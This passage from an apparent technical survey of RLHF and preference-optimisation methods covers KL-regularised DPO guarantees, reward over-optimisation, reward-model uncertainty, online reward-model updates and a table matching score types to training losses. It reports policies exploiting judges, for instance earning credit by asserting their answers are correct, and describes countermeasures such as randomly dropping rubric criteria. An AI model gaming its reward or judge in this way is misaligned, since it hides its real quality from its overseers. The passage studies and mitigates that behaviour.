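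Suppose a rare response scores 1 point above all the others, whose probabilities barely change. At $\beta = 0.03$, the KL penalty alone would let its probability relative to theirs grow by a factor of about $e^{33}$. With the extra term, the factor is about 31.

Huang and colleagues apply this to DPO and prove a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover a good policy rather than every possible policy. They show that adding a fine-tuning term to DPO, as some earlier methods do, does not give this guarantee for realistic language models. The constant $c(x)$ still cancels between two responses, so the same expression could replace the implicit reward in a pairwise squared-error loss.

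*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) instead steers the policy towards responses that the data support. In its tests, one reward model replaced human labelers, and smaller reward models were trained on its labels. The method achieved the highest true reward of the methods compared.

One way to lower uncertain scores is to use an ensemble of reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution of possible rewards, from which a formula computes a single adjusted score. The adjusted scores could be used directly in a distillation loss. Lowering uncertain scores helps only if the scorer is uncertain about the responses it gets wrong.

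One option is to update the scorer as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during policy training and gives more weight to old examples that resemble the policy's current responses. The method improved summaries and chat answers without new labels, but it requires knowing how likely the original model was to write each example. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal states to the reward model, because these states differed between normal and overoptimised responses. With a fixed dataset, the equivalent is to sample from the trained policy, score the new responses with an updated scorer and train again.

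**Changing how responses are judged can make the score harder to exploit.** Yang and colleagues remove a random 30 to 50 per cent of a rubric's criteria at each training step, using the same subset for every response to a prompt, so that no single trick earns credit every time. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to as much as 57.4 per cent, but the score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak. *OPD Before RL* addresses a narrower problem, that policies earned credit by asserting that their answers were correct. Its revised judge must quote the text that meets each criterion about content.

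### Which losses suit which scores

In the table, "pairwise MSE" means squared error on score differences, and "pointwise MSE" means squared error on single scores with the per-prompt constant included.

| Type of score | Usable losses | Required conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Hard verdict on one response | BCO or KTO; pointwise MSE | None for BCO or KTO. For MSE, score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. |
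| Hard verdict on a pair | DPO or IPO | None. Averaging several verdicts gives a soft label. |
| Calibrated probability that a response is correct | Pairwise or pointwise MSE; soft-label BCE on pairs | Use the probability itself as the reward. For BCE, apply a sigmoid to the difference between two probabilities. Use BCE on single responses only if log-odds are the intended reward, and include the per-prompt constant. |
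| Calibrated probability that one response beats another | Soft-label BCE on pairs; pairwise MSE | None for BCE. For MSE, use the log-odds as the target difference and cap probabilities near 0 and 1. |
| Bounded rating, such as 1 to 5 | Pairwise or pointwise MSE; soft-label BCE on pairs | Use mean grades, rescale by the fixed ends of the scale and set $\beta$ to match. For BCE, apply a sigmoid to the difference. Do not treat a rescaled rating as a probability. |
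| Unbounded reward | Pairwise MSE; soft-label BCE on pairs; pointwise MSE with a learned constant; QRPO | Divide by one standard deviation for the whole dataset, or adjust $\beta$, and cap extreme gaps for MSE. For BCE, apply a sigmoid to the difference. For QRPO, convert to quantiles. |
| Rank only | QRPO; DPO or IPO | For QRPO, use the response's quantile among reference samples, with a correction for ties. For DPO or IPO, turn the ranking into winners and losers. |
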